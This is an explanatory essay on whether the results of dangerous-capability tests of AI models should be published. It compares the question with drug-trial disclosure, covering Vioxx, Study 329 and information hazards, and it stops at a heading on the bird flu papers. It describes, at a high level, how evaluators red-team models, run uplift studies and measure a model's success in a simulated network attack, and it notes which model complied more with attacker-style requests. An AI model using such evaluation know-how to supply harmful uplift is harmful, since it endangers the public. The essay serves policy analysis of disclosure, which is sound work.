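# Publishing dangerous AI test results: the drug-trial rule of full disclosure and the risk of helping attackers

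## Drug trials, dangerous capability tests and why they are compared

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. AI developers run many of these tests on their own models before release, and they largely decide what the public learns about the results. Drug companies similarly used to pay for trials of their own products and choose which results to publish. The remedy was full disclosure, a rule that companies register every trial before it starts and report every result. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether that rule can apply to tests whose findings might help an attacker.

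### How a sponsored drug trial runs

A drug trial usually compares people who take a new medicine with people who take an existing treatment or a placebo. Participants are assigned to these groups at random. The sponsor, often the company that makes the drug, starts and manages the trial and arranges the funding. Doctors and researchers, called investigators, conduct it. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* describes the usual arrangement, in which companies hire academic investigators to find, recruit and look after the patients. A written protocol sets the trial's purpose, design and statistical methods in advance, and an ethics committee reviews it.

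During the trial, investigators record adverse events. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) defines an adverse event as "any unfavourable medical occurrence" in a participant who received the product, whether or not the product caused it. This includes broken arms as well as heart attacks. The definition is broad because a single case seldom shows what the drug did, but a difference in rates between the two groups can. An event is serious if it kills, threatens life, puts someone in hospital, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. When a serious reaction is unexpected and the drug may have caused it, the sponsor must send the regulator a fast-track report. The clinical study report gives the full account of the trial, including its statistics.

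Regulators therefore receive much safety information directly, but contracts partly determine what reaches everyone else. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, used freedom of information requests to obtain the protocols and agreements of 42 trials with industry involvement in Denmark. Industry fully sponsored 32 of them. The sponsor owned the data in 19 of those 32, and the documents left ownership unclear in the other 13. In 29 of the 32, the contract or protocol limited the investigators' right to publish. The sponsor could delay publication in 21 of the 42 trials. The trials date from 2012 and 2013, so practice may have changed since, although an earlier Danish sample from 2004 had shown nearly the same rate of restriction. The researchers had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents,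 which stopped them from sharing their detailed data.

### How a dangerous capability evaluation runs

Evaluators begin with a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want to do and which step an AI model might make easier. Evaluators can't let volunteers build a weapon, so they test a safe substitute for that step. They often measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task, or at its substitute, with the model than with ordinary tools such as internet search.

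The cheapest form of test is a question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. A harmless question might ask why a yeast culture has stopped growing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting such tests and illustrates it with passages from an imaginary report. In one, a model answers multiple-choice questions about laboratory troubleshooting, on which science undergraduates score 60%. A score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, but a score above 60% would be only minor evidence that it has the skill, because picking the right answer from a list is easier than helping someone in the laboratory.

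In an expert red-team exercise, specialists question the model freely and try to get harmful help from it. A harmless equivalent would be a microbiologist who spends two days asking a model to plan a batch of home-brewed beer, presses it on every vague answer, and then judges whether a beginner could have followed the advice. The result depends heavily on who the expert is, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, guidance from an industry body of AI developers, recommends that evaluators publish the participants' expertise in biology and their experience with the model.

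A controlled uplift study is the capability test most like a drug trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. For eight weeks, one group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off. The first task was to dilute a dye into a series of 15 samples with an error of at most 5%. Later tasks stood in for steps in laboratory work with viruses. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

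So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. An honest summary could lead with "no significant difference" or with "further along at almost every step". The researchers had registered their main comparison before the participants began, so readers can tell which one it was.

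Cyber evaluators can test a model by directing it to break into a practice network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports such a test on a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The simulated attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A later version finished it in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The practice network had no human defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute said it could not be sure how the model would perform against a well-defended target.

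### Who runs the tests and where results appear

Developers, outside firms and non-profits, government agencies and independent researchers all run evaluations, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?* from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED). They have different interests and disclose their results differently. A government institute may put its findings on its website, and academics may write a paper. Developers mostly use the model report, which describes a model's tests and risks and is also called a system card or model card. Every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). The contents vary a great deal. McCaslin and colleagues observe that model reports often leave out basic facts about how the developer ran a test, and their standard lists 28 items that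 a reader would need to judge a test.

### The comparison, and where it strains

In both fields, the company that profits from a product often runs or pays for the tests of its harms and controls whether the results are published. A drug company that finds a side effect has a commercial reason to say less about it, as does an AI developer that finds a dangerous capability. In well-known cases drug companies did say less, as Merck did about its painkiller Vioxx. Medicine also shows the danger of relying on weak tests. Early regulators took the absence of adverse events in small trials as proof of safety, and disasters such as thalidomide followed. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, medicine responded by demanding larger trials registered in advance, rather than concluding that trials were useless.

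The comparison with drug trials is strongest when a developer tests its own model and writes the report. It is weaker for the AI Security Institute, which has no model to sell. The novice laboratory trial falls between the two, because the Frontier Model Forum helped to pay for it and had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over the design.

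The findings themselves strain the comparison more seriously. A drug's side-effect rate helps patients and doctors, and almost nobody could use it to cause harm. A detailed account of what a model helped someone do may help an attacker, who could repeat the steps or simply learn which model to try. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, named the general problem. An information hazard is a risk that arises because true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Here the term refers to the enabling kind. One variety, the attention hazard, arises when publication mainly points an attacker towards an idea or source that was already available. It matters especially for AI tests because so much of biology and computer security is already in print. *Types of information hazards*, a forum summary of Bostrom's scheme, contrasts this with a data hazard, where the danger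 lies in specific data such as the blueprint of a weapon.

### What "publishing a result" can mean

Arguments about disclosure often go wrong because "publishing a result" can mean revealing a test's existence, its score, its method or its raw material. An evaluator can release any of these without the rest. The novice trial and the simulated attack show how they differ.

| What becomes public | Novice laboratory trial | Simulated network attack |
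|---|---|---|
| Existence: that a test took place | An entry on a registration website, made before participants began | A statement that testers ran this model on the practice network |
| Score: how it came out | 4 of 77 finished with AI models, 5 of 76 without | 3 of 10 attempts finished, 22 of 32 steps on average |
| Method: how the evaluators ran it | Who took part, which tools each group had, what counted as success | Number of steps, computing budget, absence of defenders |
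| Raw material: questions, transcripts, exploits | Participants' chat logs and search histories | The commands that the model issued and the weaknesses it used |

Items lower in the table are usually more dangerous to publish. However, even a long description of how to grade diluted dye is harmless, while a score alone can be sensitive if it singles out a model that is easy to misuse. Readers trying to judge the whole record most need to know which tests took place, because they cannot ask what happened to a test they do not know about.

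Selective reporting means publishing some studies, outcomes or analyses but not others, depending on what they showed. It can happen at any level of the table. Results-dependent disclosure is a rule under which the outcome of a test determines how much the evaluator publishes. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a version of this rule for safety reasons. Evaluators would normally name the model they tested, but not if the test uncovered an exploitable weakness that could significantly raise biological risk. The motives differ, but in both practices the results affect what gets published.

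Evaluators can withhold information in several ways. Redaction removes passages from an otherwise published document. For example, a sample question might appear with the organism's name blacked out but the question's length and difficulty still visible. Tiered access gives the public, vetted experts and responsible authorities different amounts of detail about the same study. An attestation is an outside party's public statement that it has seen the withheld material, along with its conclusions.

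Other tools let outsiders notice missing results and later changes. A registry is a public list where researchers record their studies before they know the results, so others can see if a result is never published. A hash commitment is a short published code that a computer calculates from a secret document. Changing even a comma produces a different code, so if the author later reveals the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the document existed when the code was published and has not been edited since. The code does not show whether the document was complete or truthful.

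There are three main positions on how to use these tools. Advocates of full publication argue that developers who choose what to publish will leave out harms, so they should register every test and report every result. Advocates of withholding argue that some findings would help attackers more than the public, so evaluators should withhold them. Advocates of layered disclosure argue that the public should learn that each test took place and broadly what it found, but that only people with the standing to check the hazardous details should receive them.

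## The case for publishing every result

Doctors usually learn about a drug trial from a journal article, while the company and the regulator hold a much longer report. Anyone who obtains both can count the harms the article left out. Advocates of full publication base much of their case on these counts.

### What readers of journals miss

*Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 studies that compared published and unpublished accounts of harm, most of them about drugs. The most useful comparisons were between two versions of the same trial, such as the journal article and the clinical study report. A median of 46% of the published versions contained information about adverse events, compared with 95% of the matching unpublished versions.

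Eleven of the 28 studies counted individual events. In those studies, someone who relied on the published versions would have missed between 43% and 100% of the recorded events, with a median of 64%.

This gap extends to the worst outcomes, although some of it could be sensible editing, since adverse events also include injuries like broken arms that may be unrelated to the drug. The researchers found 24 comparisons of particular harms, such as deaths, suicides and breathing problems, and in 18 of them the unpublished documents contained more cases. The share of serious events missing from the published versions ranged from 2% to 100%. That range is too wide to estimate how much is missing for any one trial, and readers of an article can't tell where in the range it falls.

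There is weaker evidence that the missing data would have changed anyone's conclusions. Golder and colleagues found 20 analyses that pooled several trials, first without the unpublished data and then with it. The extra data made the estimate of risk more precise in 15 of the 20 but seldom reversed it. Three increases in risk became statistically significant and one stopped being significant. The researchers warn against taking comfort from this, because 20 analyses are a tiny share of the thousands published and rare harms are hard to detect in any of them. They also concede that scholars who find a large gap are more likely to publish it, so the median of 64% may be too high.

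The review can't show why the numbers differ. Many of the 28 studies had no explanation for the discrepancies they found, and a clerical error looks the same as a deliberate omission. Evidence about motive has to come from internal documents, which outsiders often see only after someone sues.

### Vioxx: three heart attacks after the cut-off

Merck hoped to prove that its painkiller Vioxx caused fewer ulcers and stomach bleeds than older painkillers. In the VIGOR trial, about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. The Vioxx group had fewer ulcers and bleeds, but it had 17 heart attacks, compared with 4 in the naproxen group. The authors suggested that naproxen might have protected the heart.

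The article left out three heart attacks, all among people taking Vioxx. The trial had stopped counting heart problems a month before it stopped counting stomach problems, and these three came after the earlier date. Vioxx's benefit to the stomach was therefore counted for a month longer than its risk to the heart. Including the three raises the ratio of heart attacks on Vioxx to those on the comparison drug from about four to one to five to one.

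Merck gave the full count to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, which posted it on its website in early 2001. The journal's editors assumed that the authors had learned of the extra cases too late to include them. Then lawyers suing Merck obtained an internal memo from July 2000 showing that at least two of the authors had known about the cases more than four months before publication. The editors responded with *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), a formal warning to readers about an article that the journal has not retracted. Merck had already withdrawn Vioxx in September 2004, after a different trial also linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

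The authors replied that they had followed a cut-off date chosen in advance. This defence has some merit, since researchers fix such dates early so that nobody can move them once the results come in. But a date chosen in advance can still favour the sponsor. Readers could have judged whether this one did if the article had given both dates and the three later cases.

### Study 329: how suicidal events became "emotional lability"

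SmithKline Beecham, later GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), ran Study 329 in the 1990s to test whether its antidepressant paroxetine helped depressed teenagers. It randomly assigned 275 patients aged 12 to 18 to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or a placebo. Keller and colleagues published the results in 2001 and called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective". According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft of the paper from a summary of the sponsor's report, with limited input from the named authors.

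*No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015) reports that an FDA officer reviewed the trial in 2002 and considered it a failure because neither drug had clearly beaten the placebo. According to a figure it cites from New York's attorney general, American doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents that same year. This followed a marketing campaign that advertised the trial's "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety".

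Independent researchers eventually obtained the original documents and reanalysed the trial. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) followed the original protocol and found no benefit on any outcome the protocol had specified. On a depression scale that runs from 0 to 52, scores fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo. The protocol had set 4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. None of the four outcomes that Keller and colleagues had reported as significant was in the protocol.

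The journal article also hid much of the harm. When a patient attempted suicide, a doctor described it in ordinary words on the patient's case report form, and someone then translated those words into a standard term from a dictionary of side effects. SmithKline Beecham used its own dictionary, in which most suicidal events became "emotional lability". GSK has acknowledged in its own analysis of such events that the term also covered crying and mood changes.

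Keller and colleagues then grouped psychiatric events with headaches and dizziness under the heading "nervous system". They listed 115 such events with paroxetine and 65 with placebo, a ratio of less than two to one. Headaches and dizziness, which are common in any group of patients, made up 54 of the paroxetine events and 50 of the placebo events. Without them, the counts are 61 and 15, a ratio of about four to one.

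The article also left out any side effect that affected fewer than 5% of patients. More side effects fall below this threshold when coders split one problem across several labels. Le Noury and colleagues give the example of agitation, which a coder might enter as agitation, anxiety, nervousness, restlessness or emotional lability. A problem that affects more than 10% of patients could then go unreported because no single label reaches 5%.

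As in the Vioxx trial, the reported harms also depended on which period events were counted in. Patients tapered off the drug at the end of the eight weeks, and psychiatric events became more common during the taper. SmithKline Beecham assigned these events to a later phase of the study, and Keller and colleagues didn't analyse them separately. The counts of patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour show the combined effect of these choices.

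| Source of the count | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller and colleagues' article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's clinical study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Reanalysis, including the period of coming off the drug | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The reanalysis has weaknesses. The numbers are small, and the team ran no statistical tests on them. The team accepts that other researchers could classify three of the cases differently. One member had been an expert witness against GSK in lawsuits over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another to analyse documents for a class action about Study 329. To limit bias, the team coded the events without knowing which drug each patient had taken. GSK maintained in 2013 that the 2001 article was neither false nor misleading. Yet the article counted five patients for paroxetine, while the company's own count was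 seven.

In the trial, eleven patients on paroxetine had a serious adverse event, compared with two on placebo, but the treating doctors attributed only one of the eleven events to paroxetine. Random assignment lets researchers compare the two groups without relying on such judgements.

Correction took decades. New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data (*Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*). In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawful promotion of the drug for adolescents (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). The journal that published the article attached an expression of concern to it only on September 30, 2025 (Gizmodo, *Judge kills lawsuit against infamous study that might have increased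 teen suicides*), after a critic had sued the publisher.

In *Paroxetine and Study 329*, a letter to the journal that printed the reanalysis, the pharmacist Sasich (2015) points out that the FDA's website had shown since 1998 that paroxetine lacked proof of safety and effectiveness in children. The full Vioxx count was on the same website in 2001. So making a fact public isn't enough if the people making decisions read a different document.

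### How common these practices are

Both companies published the trials in question and shaped what went into the articles. But Heneghan, Goldacre and Mahtani (2017) report in *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* that about half of the trials that researchers register or clear with an ethics committee are never published, and that trials with positive results are twice as likely to be published as those with negative ones. Researchers also change a trial's main outcome after registering it. In a review of 27 analyses, the main outcome in the article differed from the registered one in a median of 31% of trials. A project at Oxford checked every trial in five journals for such changes and wrote to the editors about each case it found, but the editors rejected most of the letters.

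Several of the choices in Study 329 would violate the current reporting guideline for trials. In *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) ask authors to report all harms in each group and to explain how they defined and assessed them. But the guideline only works if journals and authors follow it. In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the trials of antidepressants in adolescents and found the safety reporting still incomplete. Many of those trials are old, so the finding is better evidence about the record doctors have to use than about how researchers behave now.

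### Similar openings in AI reports

An AI developer writing a model report makes many of the same choices, including which tests to mention, how to score them, when to stop testing and what counts as serious help. The evidence that developers use this freedom to hide danger is much weaker than it is for drug companies. Golder and colleagues could compare the journal article with the company's file, whereas critics of AI reports have mostly had to work from the published documents. These critics can show that a report fails to support its conclusion, but usually not what it left out.

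In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined what eight AI developers had published about their tests for biological weapons risk. Four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing on whether they ran such tests. The other four relied heavily on question benchmarks. Models had already reached near-perfect scores on most of the public benchmarks, and a high score on those is only weak evidence of danger. The developers described most of their other tests in so little detail that Ho and Berg could not assess them independently.

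Ho and Berg's main example is Anthropic's trial of how much its model Claude Opus 4 helped people plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. Anthropic gave a baseline score of 25% for people with only the internet, and treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk. That improvement would require a score of 125%, so either the scale runs past 100% or no participant could reach the threshold. Anthropic didn't state the range of possible scores, though doing so wouldn't help an attacker. Ho and Berg found other harmless details missing, such as who carried out the expert red-teaming, and concluded that fear of information hazards probably didn't explain all of the omissions. They note that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because a finding of danger brings extra safety work.

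A thin report is weak evidence of a hidden danger, however. In that case, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on the model because it could not rule out the risk, a decision Ho and Berg thought was largely justified. Anthropic also described ten biological tests, while OpenAI described four for its o3 and o4-mini models. So the developer whose report was criticised most closely had also disclosed the most, and it had erred towards caution.

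OpenAI's report on o3 shows a different problem. The model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of the four biology tests. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to its threshold for high risk but had not crossed it. That may have been right, but OpenAI didn't explain what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion. Without a rule connecting the scores to the verdict, readers can't check a judgement like this even if they have every score.

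Developers can also choose whether to test a model before or after adding safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Tests with safeguards show what an ordinary user would get, while tests without them show what someone could get if the safeguards failed or a thief copied the model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, found that most developers reported only one of the two. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only tests with safeguards, while Anthropic's reports on Claude 3 and 3.5 covered only versions that rarely refused. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model. Meta wrote one sentence about Llama 3.1, saying that it had not detected a "meaningful uplift" in what malicious users could do. It did not define "meaningful", which makes the phrase as vague as "emotional lability".

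Bowen and colleagues ran a small experiment to show why both tests matter. They gave four models multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry, mild enough not to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored between 70% and 75%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. If the researchers had reported only the knowledge scores, the two models would have looked equally risky, and if they had reported only the refusals, readers would not have seen how much o1 knew. The researchers call this a proof of concept, and all four models are now old.

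A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that a model scored about 0.15 on a set of AI research tasks, then recalculated the score as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts at each task. Readers need the higher figure to know what a patient user could achieve, but a developer could publish only the lower one without lying.

Finally, a developer can run a test many times and publish one result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Some large developers could test several private versions of a model and make only the best one public. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, the highest score would overstate their quality, because scores vary by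 chance. Developers want high scores on Chatbot Arena because it measures popularity, but on a test of dangerous capability they would be tempted to publish the lowest. The paper did not study such tests, but a reader of a model report cannot tell how many runs were behind a published score.

Developers also choose when to publish. When OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool in early 2025, it rated the underlying model a "medium" risk and promised to publish the detailed safety report later, according to Bowen and colleagues. DeepSeek released its R1 model with no safety evaluation. It has since become rarer for developers to publish nothing, but they still largely choose what goes into their reports.

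### Why advocates want to remove discretion

Almost every choice in these cases was defensible on its own. Trials need cut-off dates, coders need dictionaries, and a table of side effects has to group them somehow. But the sponsor makes dozens of these decisions knowing which answers would help sales, and outsiders can't see the alternatives it rejected. Even honest people in that position will tend to settle close calls in the way that helps sales. Asking sponsors to use their judgement responsibly therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the harms went missing through judgements like these. Requiring sponsors to register every study and report every result leaves them fewer close calls to settle.

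Advocates can add that AI developers have an excuse for secrecy that drug companies seldom had. A developer can claim that publishing a finding would endanger the public, and that explaining why would be dangerous too. This may well be true, but a developer can say the same about a finding that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell the difference. A more alarming result strengthens both the case for secrecy and the developer's commercial interest in it. Advocates expect any exception for hazardous findings to grow until it covers whatever the developer would rather not discuss.

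The drug evidence shows that sponsors who could choose what to disclose often chose in their own favour, sometimes with terrible results, but it doesn't show that they always do. Vioxx and Study 329 are famous because they went to court, so they aren't a representative sample. In the pooled analyses that Golder and colleagues examined, adding unpublished data usually didn't change the direction of the risk. Their 28 studies include the reanalysis of Study 329, so this evidence overlaps with the famous cases. Advocates reasonably reply that outsiders can't tell which sponsors are honest until the data are public, so a rule has to treat them all alike. That reply works when publication does little harm, but treating every developer as a suspect is much more harmful if publication could help someone build a weapon.

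### What full publication would need to reveal

The argument against letting testers choose what to publish does not require equal disclosure of a test's existence, score, method and raw material. A harm can go missing from the record in different ways, and an outsider needs different information to notice each one.

| How a harm goes missing | Example | What an outsider needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|
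| The sponsor never reports the study | The half of registered or approved trials that go unpublished | Existence of every study |
| The sponsor runs many tests and reports one | 27 private versions of a model | Existence and score of every run |
| Counting stops early, or starts only above a threshold | Heart attacks after the Vioxx cut-off; the 5% rule in Study 329 | Method, and complete counts |
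| A broad category dilutes a serious harm | Suicidal events pooled with headaches | A separate score for each kind of harm |
| A mild label replaces a serious one | "Emotional lability" | Raw material |

Full disclosure mostly means reporting that a test was run, its scores, and enough of the method to interpret them. For AI tests, developers would list every dangerous capability evaluation they ran, the result of each run, whether the safeguards were on, how many attempts the model had, and what result would have counted as dangerous. None of these items explains how to cause harm. Some scores may still be sensitive, but most of the omissions Ho and Berg complained about are of this harmless sort.

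Relabelling is harder to catch. If an evaluator reads a transcript in which a model gave real help and files it under "general information", only someone who reads the transcript can find the error, because the published scores will all be consistent with it. A similar problem arose in Study 329. The company's clinical study report was enough to redo the analysis of whether paroxetine worked, but Le Noury and colleagues had to go back to the patients' case report forms to check the harms, and there they found further adverse events missing from the company's listings. This is a problem for AI tests because transcripts are the part of the record most likely to help an attacker.

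However, those case report forms never became public. GSK let the researchers read about 77,000 pages through a remote connection that displayed one page at a time and allowed no printing. At least 1,000 pages were missing from the forms they checked, and reading the forms for a third of the patients took about a thousand hours. They published their own coding of the events so that others could dispute it. Catching the relabelled suicide attempts thus required independent people to read the raw material, but did not require the material to be public. Bowen and colleagues ask for something similar in AI. They want developers to publish results from before and after safeguards are added, and government institutes to test the models without safeguards, under strict security.

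This weakens the demand to abolish all discretion. If only selected readers can see the raw material, someone has to choose them and decide how they may work with it. In Study 329, GSK made those decisions, releasing the forms only after long negotiation and choosing a screen that showed one page at a time.

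## The case for withholding dangerous findings

Advocates of withholding can accept everything critics say about Vioxx and Study 329. But they worry that some readers of an AI test report may want to carry out the attack the evaluators were testing for.

### How a test report could help an attacker

Bostrom explains that the attention hazard arises because there are countless ways to do harm, so pointing out a promising one saves an attacker effort. He also describes the idea hazard, in which a general idea is dangerous even without details. Proof that something is possible can be enough, because a capable reader then knows that an attempt may succeed. *Anonymous answers*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, collects the views of eleven biosecurity experts. One of them compares this hazard with the early 1940s, when governments guarded the fact that an atomic bomb was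 possible, as well as its design.

Bostrom wrote about information in general, but his categories also apply to capability tests. A magazine that tests bicycle locks and publishes the results helps cyclists choose a lock, but it can also show thieves which locks are weak. An AI evaluation report could help an attacker in similar ways.

| What the reader learns | From the bicycle-lock test | From the AI evaluation report |
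|---|---|---|
| An idea | Some locks open without cutting | Models can help with a kind of attack the reader had not considered |
| The weakest model | One brand opened fastest | One model gave dangerous help more often than its rivals |
| The step that gets easier | The keyhole fails before the metal does | The model helped with one stage of the task and not the others |
| A method | How the tester used the tool | How the evaluators got the model to help |
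| Raw answers | A video of the lock opening | Transcripts of the model's harmful answers |

A table of scores can help attackers even if the evaluator removes every transcript. Bowen and colleagues, for example, reported that GPT-4o complied with far more attacker-style requests than o1. This helped companies choose a safer model, but it also showed attackers which of the two to try. Advocates of withholding would therefore keep back some scores as well as transcripts.

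A serious attack usually requires several kinds of knowledge. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares such a project to a puzzle in which the piece that is hardest to find is the most hazardous to publish. That piece may be practical know-how rather than an experimental result. An attacker who read a stage-by-stage account of a model's help would learn which pieces the model can supply and which they still have to find or pay for.

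The obvious objection to withholding findings is that most of this information is already public. One expert in 80,000 Hours' collection argues that anyone skilled enough to exploit an advance in biotechnology can already read the scientific literature, and that anyone less skilled couldn't do much with a new idea. Another is irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining how to misuse it.

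Lewis and colleagues think that whether to disclose an easily discovered fact depends on who the attackers are. A few sophisticated attackers will probably discover it themselves, so defenders may as well have it too. But if there are many unskilled attackers, most of them may never find even an easy fact on their own. Uplift studies often focus on beginners, the people most likely to benefit when someone points out an obscure public fact.

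Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme offers evidence for both sides. According to Lewis and colleagues, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological programme. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, reports that the group's deputy leader relied on openly published Western science. However, the group never carried out the attack it planned.

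The sceptical expert's claim that unskilled people can't use a new idea also assumes that they stay unskilled. An uplift study tests whether an AI model changes that. In the novice laboratory trial, the models of mid-2025 didn't clearly help beginners finish, which supports his claim for those models. If a later trial found a large effect, his argument would be weakest for that trial's report, which is the one people would most want to withhold.

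A third expert in the collection worries more about exaggeration than about detail. Stories about a weapon built in a garage may attract people who want to cause harm, while an honest account of the cost, the years of work and the likelihood of getting caught may put them off. If this is right, evaluators should want to publish results showing that a model was little help. But if they published those results and withheld the alarming ones, the public would be falsely reassured.

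### Where the drug comparison fails

A painkiller that damages the heart does so no matter how many people read the trial. If more doctors read it, fewer patients take the drug and the harm falls. With a dangerous AI finding, the risk of misuse can grow as more people read it. Suppose, for illustration, that one reader in a million is willing and able to misuse the finding. The chance that a hundred readers include such a person is about one in ten thousand, while ten million readers would include about ten.

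Real readers aren't a random sample of the public. Specialists are more capable of misuse than the general public, but a bigger audience includes more people who could build defences. Lewis and colleagues therefore recommend asking how much a disclosure helps good actors compared with bad ones, and choosing the form that most disadvantages the bad ones.

Unlike drug side effects, attackers can also adapt to what is published. The heart attacks in the Vioxx trial didn't become harder to prevent when the regulator posted the full count. But an attacker who reads that one model now refuses a certain kind of request can switch to another model, and one who reads how a developer detects misuse can try to avoid detection. Publication can help defenders too, by pushing a developer to fix a weakness it would have preferred to ignore. Both sides respond to what is published, and a drug regulator doesn't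 have to consider which would gain more.

Finally, nobody can take back a publication, whereas an evaluator who withholds a finding can still release it later. When the danger is uncertain, Lewis and colleagues argue for caution, since underestimating a catastrophic hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it.

The danger can also grow after publication. In *Bioinfohazards*, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish give the example of the smallpox genome, which scientists put online when nobody could build a virus from a written sequence. Making DNA to order later became cheap. An expert consulted by 80,000 Hours recalls that a 2004 report from the American National Academies favoured publishing the genetic sequences of all pathogens, because the benefit to research outweighed the risk. The expert no longer believes the benefit outweighs the risk, and doesn't know what anyone can do about the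 sequences already released. AI transcripts could pose a similar problem, because an answer that leaves a beginner stuck today might be enough once a better model can fill in the gaps.

This argument is weaker when delay causes permanent harm. Later disclosure couldn't undo the heart attacks people had on Vioxx while the published article was incomplete. The argument is also weaker when a developer runs the model on its own computers, because the developer can fix or withdraw it, and a published weakness may then be useless to attackers. The developer can't do this with copies people have already downloaded.

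### Mousepox and botulinum toxin

Biologists have had to decide whether to publish dangerous findings for longer than AI developers have, and Lewis and colleagues examine three well-known cases. In the first, Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations altered the mousepox virus and found that it killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result raised the possibility of a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus. The researchers published their findings in 2001.

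The Australian government considered publication safer than secrecy, because another team might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result could be. Critics replied that information about manipulating smallpox could only endanger the public. Another group at the same institution thought the result was predictable and nobody should have done the experiment. Other experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough and encouraged work on drugs against smallpox.

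Lewis and colleagues don't settle the argument, but they think publishing the mousepox result needed an unusually strong justification. In the worst case, someone could release a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus and threaten civilisation, and the mousepox paper gave a motivated attacker much of what they would need to make it.

In 2013, scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralise. Authors normally deposit the genetic sequence in a public database, but these scientists themselves asked to publish without doing so. The journal agreed because no antitoxin for the new type existed yet.

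That decision looked responsible, but it limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that the toxin was less novel than the original team had reported and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The secrecy was based on a mistake that it also made harder to find. Lewis and colleagues conclude that wider disclosure might have done more good than harm here, partly because the worst case was an act of terror rather than a global catastrophe.

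Defenders face the same difficulty in everyday work. Companies that make DNA to order check whether customers have requested something dangerous. One of 80,000 Hours' experts says that the American government tells these companies about only some of the sequences it considers risky, so the people screening orders may not recognise a dangerous one. Another expert struggled even to define the problem when starting work in biosecurity, because colleagues wouldn't describe it.

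Experts who favour more caution reply that defenders can still receive a finding that is withheld from the public. One of them gives national security officials a factual and detailed account, gives the wider biosecurity community a more general one, and may leave misuse out altogether when speaking to the public. Reaching defenders should be easier for some AI findings than for biological ones, since the developer is often the first defender and already has the result. However, DNA companies, network operators and rival developers whose models share the weakness don't have it. Someone has to decide which of them should receive it and then deliver it securely, which nobody managed to do in the dispute over bird flu.

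### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

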